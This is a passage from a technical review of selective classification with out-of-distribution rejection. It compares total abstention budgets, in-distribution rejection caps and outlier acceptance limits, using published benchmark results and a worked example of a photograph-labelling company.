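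Outliers that resemble the training data were also difficult. In an experiment in another appendix, the network learned 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, and the other 60 served as outliers. Plain confidence scored 0.262 (lower is better), while the two versions of the plug-in rule scored 0.290 and 0.309. When the outliers were house numbers, both versions beat plain confidence, scoring 0.195 and 0.175 against 0.238.

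### Other mixtures and costs

Narasimhan and colleagues repeated the first CIFAR-100 tests with different shares of outliers. The table shows the results when the outliers were images of house numbers, and the score that a perfect classifier and a perfect detector would get together.

| OOD share of the test set | Perfect | Black-box, residual score | SIRC, residual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.026 | 0.111 | 0.141 |
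| 50% | 0.115 | 0.204 | 0.270 |
| 75% | 0.303 | 0.377 | 0.456 |

AUC-RC values from different mixtures are not comparable, because with more outliers even a perfect rejector has to accept more of them under a small budget. The black-box score more than triples from the first row to the last, but this does not show that the method became worse. Within each mixture, one of the plug-in methods was best on all five collections.

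The joint risk matches the method's objective only when half the inputs are OOD. It weights one accepted outlier the same as three ID errors in every row, but the objective would weight it the same as nine in the first row and only one in the last. The tests also matched the rejection rate separately for each mixture, so they do not show how a fixed threshold would perform as the share of outliers rises.

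Other tests kept half the inputs OOD and set c_fn to 0.5 or 0.9, so one outlier counted as much as one or nine ID errors. One of the plug-in methods again did best on every collection. Whether its lead grew with c_fn depended on the collection, although Narasimhan and colleagues say that the gap between the best and second-best methods grows. On house numbers, the lead of the best plug-in method over the best competitor grew from 0.017 to 0.097, but it fell from 0.023 to 0.012 on textures and from 0.033 to 0.008 on LSUN-R.

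### Results under a limit on ID rejections

Franc and colleagues tested their method, POSCOD, with a 50-layer network pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They set c_fn to 0.5 and used a wild sample that was half OOD. Its outliers came from the same collections as the test outliers but were different images. The table gives the AuSRT in percent.

| Method | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
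|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| POSCOD's density ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| SIRC with POSCOD's ratio | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| SIRC with a ratio from the ordinary sigmoid | 11.27 | 9.28 | 4.34 | 5.94 | 7.22 |
| POSCOD | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

On SSB-Hard, whose classes are similar to those of ImageNet, POSCOD scored 6.37 and SIRC, using the same learned ratio, scored 14.27. Confidence alone and the ratio alone each did much worse than POSCOD everywhere, which supports the theory that a good rule needs both.

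SIRC did better with a ratio from the ordinary sigmoid than with POSCOD's ratio, so the claim that POSCOD wins "by a large margin" depends on which ratio SIRC uses. On iNaturalist, POSCOD leads SIRC by 3.86 points when both use POSCOD's ratio, but by only 0.18 points when SIRC uses the sigmoid ratio.

Much of SIRC's disadvantage seems to come from how users set its constants. In a separate test, Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from clean outliers and chose the best constants for each method on the test images, which no company could do in practice. SIRC's score on SSB-Hard then improved from 13.24 to 6.59, while the sum of the two scores improved only from 6.10 to 5.88. On NINCO, the tuned SIRC was slightly better than the tuned sum, at 6.61 against 6.67. Multiplying the scores can therefore come close to the optimal rule if someone finds the right constants. The sum is more practical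 because a formula gives its weight, so it needs no outliers for tuning.

The ratio from the wild sample also did better than the one from clean outliers on four of the five collections, although clean outliers should contain more information. The two tests used different sigmoids, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

POSCOD has another advantage over plain confidence and the usual OOD detectors, because they are trained without outliers. Franc and colleagues also tried adding ordinary OOD scores to confidence, and these sums did far worse than POSCOD. The best ordinary sum scored 17.40 on SSB-Hard, almost the same as plain confidence. SIRC with the ordinary score GradNorm did slightly better, at 16.99. It also beat the ordinary sums on NINCO, but they did better on the other three collections. Franc and colleagues claim that the sum is the best available method only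 when it has reasonable estimates of both quantities.

The main results do not include the full loss-based method of Narasimhan and colleagues. The closest substitute is the sum with a ratio from the ordinary sigmoid, which scored 0.7 to 1.4 points worse than POSCOD. This comparison does not test their method directly, because they correct the ratio with certified inliers.

### When a method has to meet two limits

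In the synthetic test mentioned earlier, from the 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues, one of four methods could not accept 70 percent of ID inputs without accepting more than 20 percent of outliers. The test also shows how standard measures can hide such a failure. The ID inputs are single numbers from three classes, which follow bell curves centered at −1, 1 and 3. The outliers make up a quarter of all inputs and cluster tightly around 3. All four methods use the best possible classifier and the exact densities, so they differ only in their rejection scores.

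| Rejection score | Error rate on accepted ID inputs | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) alone | 15.7% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| e(x) + 0.2 g(x) | 14.3% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| e(x) alone | Cannot meet the limits | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| e(x) plus the best multiple of g(x) | 13.3% | 0.88 | 0.86 |

OSCR is a standard measure of how accurately a classifier labels the in-distribution (ID) inputs it accepts, at different acceptance rates for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The method that uses e(x) alone ties for the best OSCR but cannot meet the limits. At 3, in the middle of the outliers, the classifier's confidence in its answer is about 91 percent. A confidence rule therefore rejects the ambiguous ID inputs between the curves first, and it reaches the limit on ID rejections before it has rejected enough outliers.

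AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for classification errors. The method that uses g(x) alone gets a top AUROC score, yet it has the highest error rate of the three methods that meet the limits. A company that looked at only one of these measures could choose a poor method.

The same paper also runs tests on real images, but it sets the cap on OOD acceptance for each collection at the highest rate that any compared method reached, so no method could fail. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, adding a nearest-neighbour score to confidence reduced the error rate only from 0.676 to 0.652 percent. The paper also chooses the weight on the second score using the same images it tests on. Since a weight of zero gives plain confidence, the combination could not have a higher error rate than confidence alone.

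### What has changed since 2025

The results above are from 2023 and 2024, and those on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 come from ResNet classifiers. Heng and Soh tested newer models in *Know When to Abstain*. These included a version of CLIP, which matches images to written class names, and EVA, a more accurate classifier with a fixed list of classes.

Most of their unfamiliar inputs are sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images of ImageNet classes, mixed with ordinary photographs of the same classes. Each of these inputs has a correct answer, so they are not outliers in the sense used so far, and rejecting all of them would waste budget. The measure is the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, over all inputs together, with every wrong answer counting equally. The table gives this area multiplied by 100, averaged over seven test sets for CLIP and four for EVA.

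| Rejection score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 8.43 | 5.43 |
| SIRC | 14.8 | 5.87 |
| Gap between the two highest raw outputs | 5.67 | 4.11 |
| The same gap plus a distance score | 5.01 | 3.86 |

SIRC, the main competing method in the earlier papers, did worse than plain confidence on both models. With CLIP, it did worse even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, scoring 16.3 against 9.08 for plain confidence (lower is better), so unfamiliar inputs cannot be the only cause. The Energy score did even worse on CLIP, and its average, after adjusting for the model's own error rate, was worse than that of random rejection.

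The gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs, which Liang and colleagues had proposed as a score, beat both SIRC and plain confidence. Heng and Soh improved it by adding a second score for whether an image's features lie closer to training images that the classifier labelled correctly or to those it got wrong. They adjust the weight so that neither score overwhelms the other, which the black-box method of Narasimhan and colleagues does not do. Heng and Soh report that their methods also did best on images from new classes, in an experiment in an appendix.

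These results support adding two scores, but they do not show whether the plug-in rules still perform best on newer models, because Heng and Soh's main comparisons include neither POSCOD nor the methods of Narasimhan and colleagues.

Liang and colleagues criticised earlier work on joint rejection, including SIRC, for still evaluating ID errors and OOD detection separately. Like Heng and Soh, they define coverage over all inputs seen in deployment, which corresponds to an overall abstention budget rather than a limit on rejecting ID inputs.

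None of these papers compares a total budget with an ID limit on the same stream of inputs in its main results. The photograph company therefore can't learn from them which limit would leave fewer mistakes for the same amount of reviewing. To find out, it could use one week's photographs to set a threshold for each limit, then count the reviews, rejected cats and dogs, and wrong labels that each threshold produces over the following weeks.

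## Is a total budget easier to set than separate rates?

Since the experiments do not show which limit leaves fewer mistakes, a company might choose the one that is easier to set. Narasimhan and colleagues think this is the total budget. They call the overall rejection rate "a more intuitive quantity" for a practitioner to constrain.

The remark appears in parentheses in an appendix passage on why Katz-Samuels and colleagues' way of using the wild sample fails under a total budget. It comes with no user study, example or citation. The wording is the same in the July 2023 preprint and the 2024 ICLR conference paper.

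In the main text of the preprint, Narasimhan and colleagues make a similar claim, which the main text of the ICLR paper leaves out. They suggest that users may find it "more natural" to specify c_fn and a total budget than to specify penalties for rejecting ID inputs and accepting outliers. This is a reasonable argument for caps over penalties, since often nobody knows how large the penalty for a rejection should be. But an ID limit is also a cap, so the argument does not favour a total budget over an ID limit.

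An appendix to the ICLR paper also cites Xia and Bouganis for support. According to Narasimhan and colleagues, Xia and Bouganis prefer a limit on total coverage to a limit on rejecting correctly classified ID inputs, because the second limit doesn't count any other rejections. This objection applies only partly to an ordinary ID limit, which excludes rejected outliers but includes rejected cats and dogs that were misclassified.

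Franc and colleagues also describe the ID limit in their own version as "straightforward, intuitive", and they grant in an appendix that both versions are intuitive. It is more useful to compare what a company has to know to set each limit and how it can check that it has met the limit.

### Deriving the number from review capacity

The best argument for a total budget is that a company can often calculate it from review capacity, as Pietraszek did. If the reviewer can look at 150 of the 1,000 photographs that arrive each day, the budget is 15 percent. An ID limit can't be calculated as directly, because the number of reviews also depends on how many outliers the classifier detects.

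A rejection rate of 15 percent produces 150 rejections a day only on average. If the classifier rejects each of 1,000 independent photographs with probability 0.15, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 11, and the reviewer would receive more than 150 photographs on nearly half of all days. To keep the number within 150 on all but about one day in forty, the company would have to set the rate at about 13 percent. The rate would have to be lower still to allow for busy days, since 13 percent of 1,200 photographs is 156.

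If customers can wait until the evening, the company can avoid this problem by ranking the day's photographs by v(x), the harm avoided per unit of budget, and sending the top 150 to the reviewer. This meets the cap exactly. The company could not enforce an ID limit this way, because it would not know which photographs counted toward it.

A reviewer's real limit is usually time, and some photographs take longer than others. Suppose a cat or dog takes a minute, an outlier takes ten seconds, and the reviewer has 150 minutes. On the four-group day, groups D and C take 67 minutes, which leaves time for 83 blurry photographs from group B. The reviewer handles 233 photographs, and about 34 wrong acceptances remain, compared with 67 under a budget of 150 photographs. The optimal rule can handle a budget in minutes because it allows different weights for ID and OOD rejections. To check such a budget,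 the company would time the reviewer instead of counting rejections.

### Research on reviewers with limited time

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also treats human experts' capacity as a constraint. In its setting, a language model either answers or passes the case to an expert. The system learns when to defer from the experts' feedback, which arrives late and depends on which cases it deferred. Because capacity is limited, the cost of deferring is "state dependent rather than fixed".

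For the photograph company, one more rejection is a small burden when the reviewer is idle and a larger one when a queue has built up. The company could therefore change λ during the day. Using values from the earlier search, it could set λ to 0.3 when the queue is empty, which sends groups B, C and D to the reviewer, and to 0.7 when the queue is long, which sends only group D. A fixed daily percentage only approximates this policy.

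A single total may be too coarse when there are several reviewers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes work by Alves and colleagues (2024) that gives each expert a separate workload limit and assigns cases using estimates of the experts' errors. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) also assigns tasks under capacity limits.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets both a lower and an upper bound on a person's workload. Its model tracks how much work the person has already done, because performance varies with workload. This affects how large a budget should be. A reviewer who made no mistakes would prevent 20 wrong labels by checking 50 photographs from group B. A tired reviewer who mislabels one photograph in ten would prevent only 15.

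This research supports deriving a limit from staffing, and its limits apply to people's total workload. But it develops methods for working within a limit, so it is not evidence about which limit people find more intuitive. To test that directly, researchers could ask operators to set a total budget and an ID limit for the same stream of inputs, then compare the resulting workload and errors with what the operators had wanted.

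### Checking the limit after launch

A company can monitor its overall rejection rate by counting rejections, without knowing which inputs were OOD. In ten days it receives 10,000 photographs. If these are independent and the true rate is 15 percent, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.15 × 0.85/10,000) ≈ 0.0036

or about 0.36 percentage points. A measured rate of 17 percent would be a clear sign that something had changed. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because customers may upload several similar photographs at once.

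To measure the ID rejection rate, the company also has to know how many photographs showed a cat or a dog, but the reviewer checks only the rejected ones. Suppose 50 of the day's 150 rejected photographs show a cat or a dog, and the company knows only that between 80 and 95 percent of all 1,000 photographs do. The ID rejection rate is then between 5.3 and 6.3 percent. So a rough estimate of the ID share is often enough to check an ID limit, provided that someone reviews the rejected inputs.

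The OOD acceptance rate is much harder to check, because someone has to search for outliers among the photographs the classifier accepted. A random sample of 1,000 photographs contains about 100 outliers. If the classifier accepts 20 percent of outliers, the estimate from this sample has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,600 outliers, and therefore about 16,000 photographs, although the reviewer would already have seen the ones the classifier rejected.

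Deciding what counts as an outlier can also be difficult. In NINCO, one of the image collections that Franc and colleagues used, a marbled newt is an outlier but a common newt is not. To use another collection, Tiny-ImageNet, as outliers for CIFAR-100, they kept only 6,526 of its 10,000 validation images, because the rest overlapped in meaning with the CIFAR-100 classes. The photograph company would have to make similar decisions about wolves, toy dogs and cartoon cats.

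### Setting the limit before launch

The ID rejection rate is the easiest of the three to set in advance, because the company can choose the threshold using only held-out photographs of cats and dogs. With 10,000 such photographs and a 5 percent limit, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.22 percentage points. The ID rejection rate stays the same whatever outliers arrive, as long as customers' photographs of cats and dogs resemble the held-out ones.

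Those photographs cannot show what the overall rejection rate will be. Suppose the company expects up to 20 percent of inputs to be OOD and thinks the classifier will reject between 50 and 90 percent of them. With an ID rejection rate of 5 percent, the overall rate could be anything from 5 percent, if no outliers arrive, to

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%

A company that already runs a similar service can count how many of a week's recorded photographs the new classifier would reject at each value of λ, if their mixture matches the one it expects after launch. Methods that learn the density ratio from a wild sample need recorded inputs anyway, so a total budget may require little extra data. However, the company should use different photographs for training and for counting.

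The total-budget rule also uses the ID share π_in, but Narasimhan and colleagues report that their estimators are robust to the value the user enters. An earlier example suggests why a small error may do little harm. With the true ID share of 90 percent and c_fn at 0.1, the rule rejected the blurry dog before the possible fox. If the company enters 95 percent instead, v(x) falls to 0.43 for the dog and rises to 0.49 for the possible fox, so the order reverses. The company can still meet its budget by adjusting λ until the rule rejects the right number of inputs. Rejecting 100 inputs like the possible fox would prevent 41 wrong answers, compared with 45 for 100 inputs like the dog.

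To set a limit on OOD acceptance, the company needs either examples of outliers or a wild sample whose ID share it knows accurately. Suppose it has 10,000 wild photographs, 90 percent of them ID, and the classifier accepts 85 percent of the sample. To calculate the OOD acceptance rate, the company has to divide by the OOD share of 0.1, so a standard error of 0.36 percentage points in the wild acceptance rate becomes 3.6 points in the OOD rate.

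An error in the ID share can be even more damaging. On the four-group day, the company accepts no outliers if it rejects groups C and D. But if it has the right acceptance rates and puts the ID share at 89 percent instead of 90, it will calculate an OOD acceptance rate of 8.6 percent. That estimate is too inaccurate to enforce a 2 percent limit.

| Quantity to limit | What the company needs to set it before launch | How it can check it after launch |
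|---|---|---|
| Overall rejection rate | Unlabelled inputs with the expected mixture | Count all rejections |
| ID rejection rate | Held-out ID inputs | Review rejected inputs and estimate the ID share |
| OOD acceptance rate | Outliers, or a wild sample with an accurately known ID share | Search accepted inputs for outliers |

### The budget is not the only number

With a total budget, the company still has to choose the outlier cost c_fn, which affects how the classifier divides its rejections between ID and OOD inputs. This weakens the claim that a total budget is easy to set, but it is not a reason to prefer the ID limit of Franc and colleagues, which also needs an outlier cost.

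Few people could say whether c_fn should be 0.1 or 0.3. It is easier to ask how many mislabelled cats and dogs would be as bad as one labelled outlier. If the answer is k, rearranging the earlier formula for how many ID errors one outlier is worth gives

c_fn = k(1 − π_in)/[π_in + k(1 − π_in)]

If k is 3 and one input in ten is OOD, c_fn is 0.25. The formula needs a small adjustment under an ID limit, because the objective in that case divides errors by the number of accepted ID inputs.

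Franc and colleagues argue that an ID limit does not depend on the OOD share. Because the formula contains that share, their argument holds only once someone has chosen the outlier cost. A company that weighs individual mistakes against each other needs the share to choose that cost, whichever limit it adopts. It can do without the share only if it can directly compare the importance of the error rate on accepted ID inputs with that of the OOD acceptance rate.

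Another option is to minimise ID errors while limiting both the ID rejection rate and the OOD acceptance rate. The company then has to choose a second limit instead of c_fn, and the two limits may conflict. Each of the three approaches therefore requires two numbers. The advantage of the total budget is that one of its numbers may come directly from the staffing plan.

### Which need does each limit serve?

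The choice between an ID limit and a total limit depends on the application, as Franc and colleagues accept. When reviewers are scarce, a total limit is the natural choice because every rejection adds to their queue.

If the company promises that at least 95 percent of customers who send a picture of a cat or dog will get an immediate answer, it needs an ID limit. A 15 percent total budget does not guarantee this, because all the rejected pictures could be of cats and dogs.

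Some systems must handle unfamiliar inputs safely. A program that identifies tablets for a pharmacy, for example, should almost never name a type of tablet it was not trained on. This requirement limits the OOD acceptance rate, and the pharmacy may have to collect unfamiliar tablets to test it, even if that is inconvenient. A low total or ID rejection rate would not show that the program is safe.

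Even an ID limit may not support a promise to every customer, because it applies to the average over all ID inputs. If photos of black dogs indoors make up 4 percent of the cat and dog photos, the classifier could reject every one of them and still meet a 5 percent limit. In their preprint, Narasimhan and colleagues leave their method's effect on rare subgroups to future work. A company concerned about such a group would have to measure that group's rejection rate separately, whether it limits the total or the ID rate.

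## What happens when the share of unfamiliar inputs changes?

The number of outliers that customers send can change from one week to the next, and this is Franc and colleagues' main objection to a total budget. The best rule under a total budget depends on the OOD share, whereas their own formulation does not. They conclude that the total-budget version is "not applicable in a nonstationary setup", meaning one where the mixture changes over time.

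Their experiments do not test this claim, because they vary the OOD share of the wild sample used for training but keep every evaluation mixture half OOD.

### Three days at the photograph company

This example compares the usual day of 900 cats and dogs and 100 outliers with a day that has no outliers and a day that has 400. On the day with 400, group C contains 160 foxes and rabbits and group D contains 240 cars and buildings, the same proportions as on the usual day. The cats and dogs are the same on all three days, and the company still counts every wrong label equally.

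| Rule | Outliers that day | Photographs rejected | Cats and dogs rejected | Outliers labelled | Cats and dogs mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% budget, re-tuned each day | 0 | 135 | 135 | 0 | 23 |
| | 100 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 67 |
| | 400 | 195 | 0 | 205 | 77 |
| 5% ID cap | 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 68 |
| | 100 | 141 | 45 | 4 | 68 |
| | 400 | 429 | 45 | 16 | 68 |
| 15% rule from the usual day, left unchanged | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 67 |
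| | 100 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 67 |
| | 400 | 450 | 50 | 0 | 67 |

When 400 outliers arrive, the re-tuned budget allows 195 rejections, all of them in group D. The classifier labels the other 45 photographs in that group and everything in group C. Under the ID cap, the classifier labels far fewer outliers, but the reviewer receives 429 photographs instead of 141. The extra reviewing accounts for the whole difference, since a total budget of 33 percent would lead to the same rejections.

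A percentage budget doesn't keep the workload constant either. If the reviewer can still check only 150 photographs, the budget has to fall to 11.5 percent, and the classifier labels 250 outliers.

The figures for the re-tuned budget assume that the company raises c_fn from 0.1 to 0.31, the new OOD share. If it leaves c_fn at 0.1, an accepted outlier counts only a quarter as much as an ID error. The company then uses its budget to reject all 150 photographs in group B but only 45 outliers, and the classifier labels the other 355 outliers. The ID-cap rule rejects the same photographs at either value of c_fn.

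On the day without outliers, the total-budget rule instead rejects 135 blurry cats and dogs from group B. This prevents 54 mistakes but rejects 15 percent of the cats and dogs, three times the ID cap. The ID-cap rule still rejects 45 photographs from group C because they look like foxes, which prevents only 9 mistakes. Rejecting 45 from group B would have prevented 18.

A rule that ignores the OOD share can therefore waste rejections when outliers are rare. If outliers always split between groups C and D in the same proportions, rejecting group C is the better use of the ID allowance only when more than 25 outliers arrive in a day. The rule is still optimal for the goal that Franc and colleagues set, because that goal depends on the proportion of outliers accepted, regardless of how many arrive.

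A company need not use its whole review budget on a day without outliers. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) defines the saving from a review as the mistakes it would prevent minus its cost, which includes the reviewer's expected errors. With a budget of k reviews, the best policy is to review the k cases with the largest savings, or fewer if the savings reach zero first. If a review costs half as much as a mistake and the reviewer is always right, the company should review groups C and D on the usual day and nothing on the day without outliers.

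### The fewest outliers a budget can let through

Some of the 205 accepted outliers were unavoidable whatever the detector. A budget of b allows the classifier to reject at most a fraction b of all inputs. Even if every rejected input is an outlier, the classifier can therefore reject at most b/(1 − π_in) of the outliers. When the OOD share is larger than b,

P_out(r(x) = 0) ≥ 1 − b/(1 − π_in)

A 15 percent budget allows 195 rejections among 1,300 photographs, so if 400 of them are outliers, even a perfect detector accepts at least 205 outliers, or 51 percent. That minimum rises to 70 percent when outliers make up 50 percent of the inputs, and to 80 percent when they make up 75 percent.

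The formula also gives the smallest budget that can meet a safety requirement. If half the inputs are OOD and the company must accept at most 2 percent of them, it needs a total budget of at least 49 percent, even if it rejects no cats or dogs.

### What a fixed threshold keeps constant

On the usual day, the 15 percent rule rejects groups C and D. If the company keeps the same threshold, the rule still rejects both groups on the other two days. It then rejects 34.6 percent of all photographs when 400 outliers arrive and 5.6 percent when none do.

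The rule rejects 5.6 percent of the cats and dogs and all the outliers on every day, so its overall rejection rate is

5.6% + 94.4% × OOD share

Without re-tuning, a total-budget rule therefore behaves like a rule with an ID cap of 5.6 percent. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their rule depend on the budget and the ID share. But those constants are set when the rule is designed, and a deployed classifier won't adjust its threshold by itself if the share changes.

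The formula assumes that only the number of outliers changes. If customers start sending statues of dogs instead of cars, the OOD rejection rate can change too. A change in the cat and dog pictures, such as more blur from a new phone camera, can also push the ID rejection rate above its cap.

*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) measured how much abstention rates can change when the threshold stays fixed. Its models predict numbers instead of classes, and each threshold was set to accept 70 percent of inputs. With a selector learned together with the predictor, the abstention rate rose on shifted data by a median of 19.3 percentage points over 18 datasets. With a simpler selector, which rejects an input when the predicted range is too wide, it rose by a median of 4.6 points.

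A large increase in rejections isn't necessarily a fault, because a selector that detects unfamiliar inputs should reject more of them when more arrive. The simpler selector sometimes rejected fewer. Still, a large increase could put a company with a fixed number of reviewers well over its abstention budget.

Liang and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to set the threshold beforehand on a calibration set. This gives the intended coverage only if the calibration set has the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs as deployment.

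### Re-tuning on current inputs

To keep to a total budget, the company has to reset the threshold using recent photographs. The photographs don't need labels, but yesterday's will give the wrong threshold if the surge begins today.

Changing the threshold alone may not be enough, because the ranking v(x) depends on c_fn and the ID share. Suppose the company has no outliers one day but keeps the old ranking, which puts group C ahead of group B. Its 135 rejections then cover all 50 photographs in group C and 85 in group B, preventing 44 mistakes instead of 54.

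If customers need an immediate answer, the company can adjust the threshold after every photograph. Suppose v(x) always lies between 0 and 1, and the classifier rejects x when v(x) exceeds a threshold θ. After each decision, the company sets

new θ = θ + η(r(x) − b)

where η is a small step size. A rejection raises the threshold, and an acceptance lowers it slightly. Once the threshold goes above 1, the classifier rejects nothing until it comes back down, and once it goes below 0, the classifier rejects everything until it comes back up. The threshold therefore stays within a range of length 1 + η. Adding up the changes over n photographs shows that the average rejection rate differs from b by at most

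(1 + η)/(ηn)

With η at 0.05 and 10,000 photographs, the bound is about 0.2 percentage points. It holds for any sequence of inputs, even one an attacker chooses. So Franc and colleagues overstate the problem when they call a total limit inapplicable to a changing mixture. The company can keep to the budget, but it cannot also keep the number of accepted outliers low.

Much recent work on changing streams controls the error rate and lets the abstention rate vary. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for language models that choose among fixed options, aims to keep the error rate on answered inputs below a limit as the stream's distribution changes. It may receive a batch of labelled data after each change. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses labels for a random sample of recent inputs to calculate an upper bound on the error rate on answered inputs, and also sets a minimum coverage.

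*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested sudden, frequent and gradual changes between two sets of questions. After a sudden change, a competing method's risk rose sharply, while the paper's method, ExAUL, kept its risk under control. When random noise replaced the confidence score half the time, ExAUL still moved towards its risk target, but more slowly and with more abstentions. A company with one reviewer might not be able to handle the extra abstentions.

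### When someone sends outliers on purpose

An attacker who wants the classifier to label a fox as a dog could first send it many photographs of cars. On the usual day, the 15 percent budget covers groups C and D exactly. If the attacker adds 106 photographs of cars and the company re-tunes, group D contains 166 photographs and the budget is just under 166. The cars use up all the rejections, so the classifier labels all 40 foxes and rabbits in group C. The attacker does not have to fool the detector, because the system rejects obvious outliers first.

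Under the ID cap, the same cars don't change the fox's chance of rejection, but they do go to the reviewer. If the attacker sends 300 cars, the reviewer receives 441 photographs and can check only 150, leaving a backlog of 291 at the end of the day. A few days of this would make the review useless to most customers, even though the classifier still met its ID cap.

An attacker can also alter individual inputs. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes attacks that make a system send inputs to the wrong expert, such as one who charges for each query.

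### Ways to respond

The simplest precaution is an alarm on the rejection rate. With the threshold fixed at its usual value, a surge to 400 outliers produces about 35 rejections in the first 100 photographs instead of 15, more than five standard deviations above normal. If the rejection rate for each distribution has not changed, the company can also calculate from the overall rejection rate of 34.6 percent that 30.8 percent of the photographs are OOD.

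If the threshold is continuously re-tuned, the rejection rate stays near 15 percent whatever arrives, so it no longer reveals a change in the inputs. The company should watch the threshold instead, which would rise until only photographs from group D could exceed it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) suggests another check, a statistical test for differences between the features of old and new inputs.

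An alarm does not show whether the company is receiving more cars or more blurry dogs, so someone has to look at the photographs. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), an expert labels every rejected input and a small random sample of accepted ones. The system uses these labels to estimate the OOD acceptance rate and reset the threshold. The expert needs the random sample to find new kinds of outliers that the detector accepts. This method controls OOD acceptance, but the expert must label more inputs as rejections increase.

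*ASAT* (2025) also learns from human labels, and it updates the OOD score as well as the threshold. Its guarantees assume that the OOD distribution does not change. The paper suggests detecting changes and restarting the method after each one, but leaves a full analysis to future work.

The company could combine the 15 percent budget with a 5 percent cap on ID rejections, and these two limits cannot conflict. On the day without outliers, the ID cap limits rejections to 45 cats and dogs instead of 135. On the busy day, with 400 outliers, the total budget keeps rejections at 195, so the classifier still labels 205 outliers. The combination protects customers with ordinary photographs and the reviewer, but it does not make the labels safer.

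The company also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the queue of cases waiting for an expert has a maximum length, and when it is full, the system gives the language model's answer. An attacker could exploit this default by filling the queue before sending the important input. The paper's guarantees assume that every query comes from the same distribution, so they don't cover a surge in unfamiliar inputs.

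A safer default is to return no label. The company could do this automatically for group D, which contains no cats or dogs, and use its 195 reviews on group C. On the day with 400 outliers, group C has 210 photographs, so the classifier would label only 15 of them. About 11 of those would be outliers, compared with 205 labeled outliers when reviewers also check the cars.

This works because the budget now limits reviews instead of rejections. A real detector would sometimes put a cat in group D, and the cat's owner would get neither a label nor a review. The company would therefore need a limit on automatic refusals of familiar (ID) inputs.

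### Guarantees that hold for any inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) examines what a classifier can guarantee if an adversary chooses the unfamiliar inputs. Inputs arrive one at a time from a fixed "clean" distribution, and the adversary can insert as many others as it likes. Every wrong answer counts against the classifier, but abstentions count only on clean inputs. This scoring is the online equivalent of limiting ID rejections alone.

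The results depend on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. A larger d means a more flexible set of classifiers. For a known clean distribution, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a method that makes at most

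d log(1 + T)/log(4/3)

mistakes over T inputs, with an expected number of clean abstentions of at most two. If d is 10 and T is a million, this allows about 480 mistakes, however many inputs the adversary inserted.

The bounds are much weaker when the clean distribution is unknown. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, over T inputs, an adversary can force the combined number of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs to grow at least as fast as √T, even when d is 1. The adversary divides the stream into about √T blocks and makes only one of them clean, so that the learner cannot tell which. Each abstention has about a 1 in √T chance of falling on a clean input, and each answer has at least a comparable chance of being wrong, so the expected total is about √T.

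Blanchard and colleagues show that if the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the learner can trade mistakes against abstentions on clean inputs. Ignoring constant factors, it can make T^a mistakes and dT^(1−a) clean abstentions for any 0 ≤ a < 1. They also prove that no method can improve on this tradeoff for every set of classifiers.

These results do not cover photographs of cars, because they rely on the assumption that even inserted inputs have a correct label that one of the available classifiers would give. They would apply to strange pictures of cats and dogs. They also place no limit on abstentions for inserted inputs, so a reviewer could still be sent too many to handle. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. When it abstains, it only waits for the answer, so abstaining on an attacker's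 inputs makes it no slower than an ordinary processor.

In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) count abstentions on all inputs. They compare the learner with the classifier that, in hindsight, would have made no mistakes with the fewest abstentions. Over T inputs, for any exponent a above 0 and up to 1, their methods make at most T^a mistakes and, ignoring logarithmic factors, about T^(1−a) more abstentions than that classifier. But that classifier also abstains often if the stream is difficult, so the guarantee does not set a fixed abstention budget.

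Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge a price for every abstention. Their method sees the whole batch of n unlabelled test inputs before it decides. It considers every classifier that agrees with the training labels, and chooses its abstentions to minimise the worst loss that any of them would imply. If an adversary replaces some of the test inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss is at most

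ε × (fraction replaced) + [2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)]/n

where ε is the price of an abstention and a mistake costs 1. With ε at 0.2, d at 10, n at 10,000, δ at 0.05 and 30 percent of the inputs replaced, the bound is 0.06 + 0.029, or about 0.09. The classifier can therefore make mistakes on no more than 9 percent of inputs. The bound would still allow it to abstain on up to 45 percent, because 0.2 × 0.45 is 0.09.

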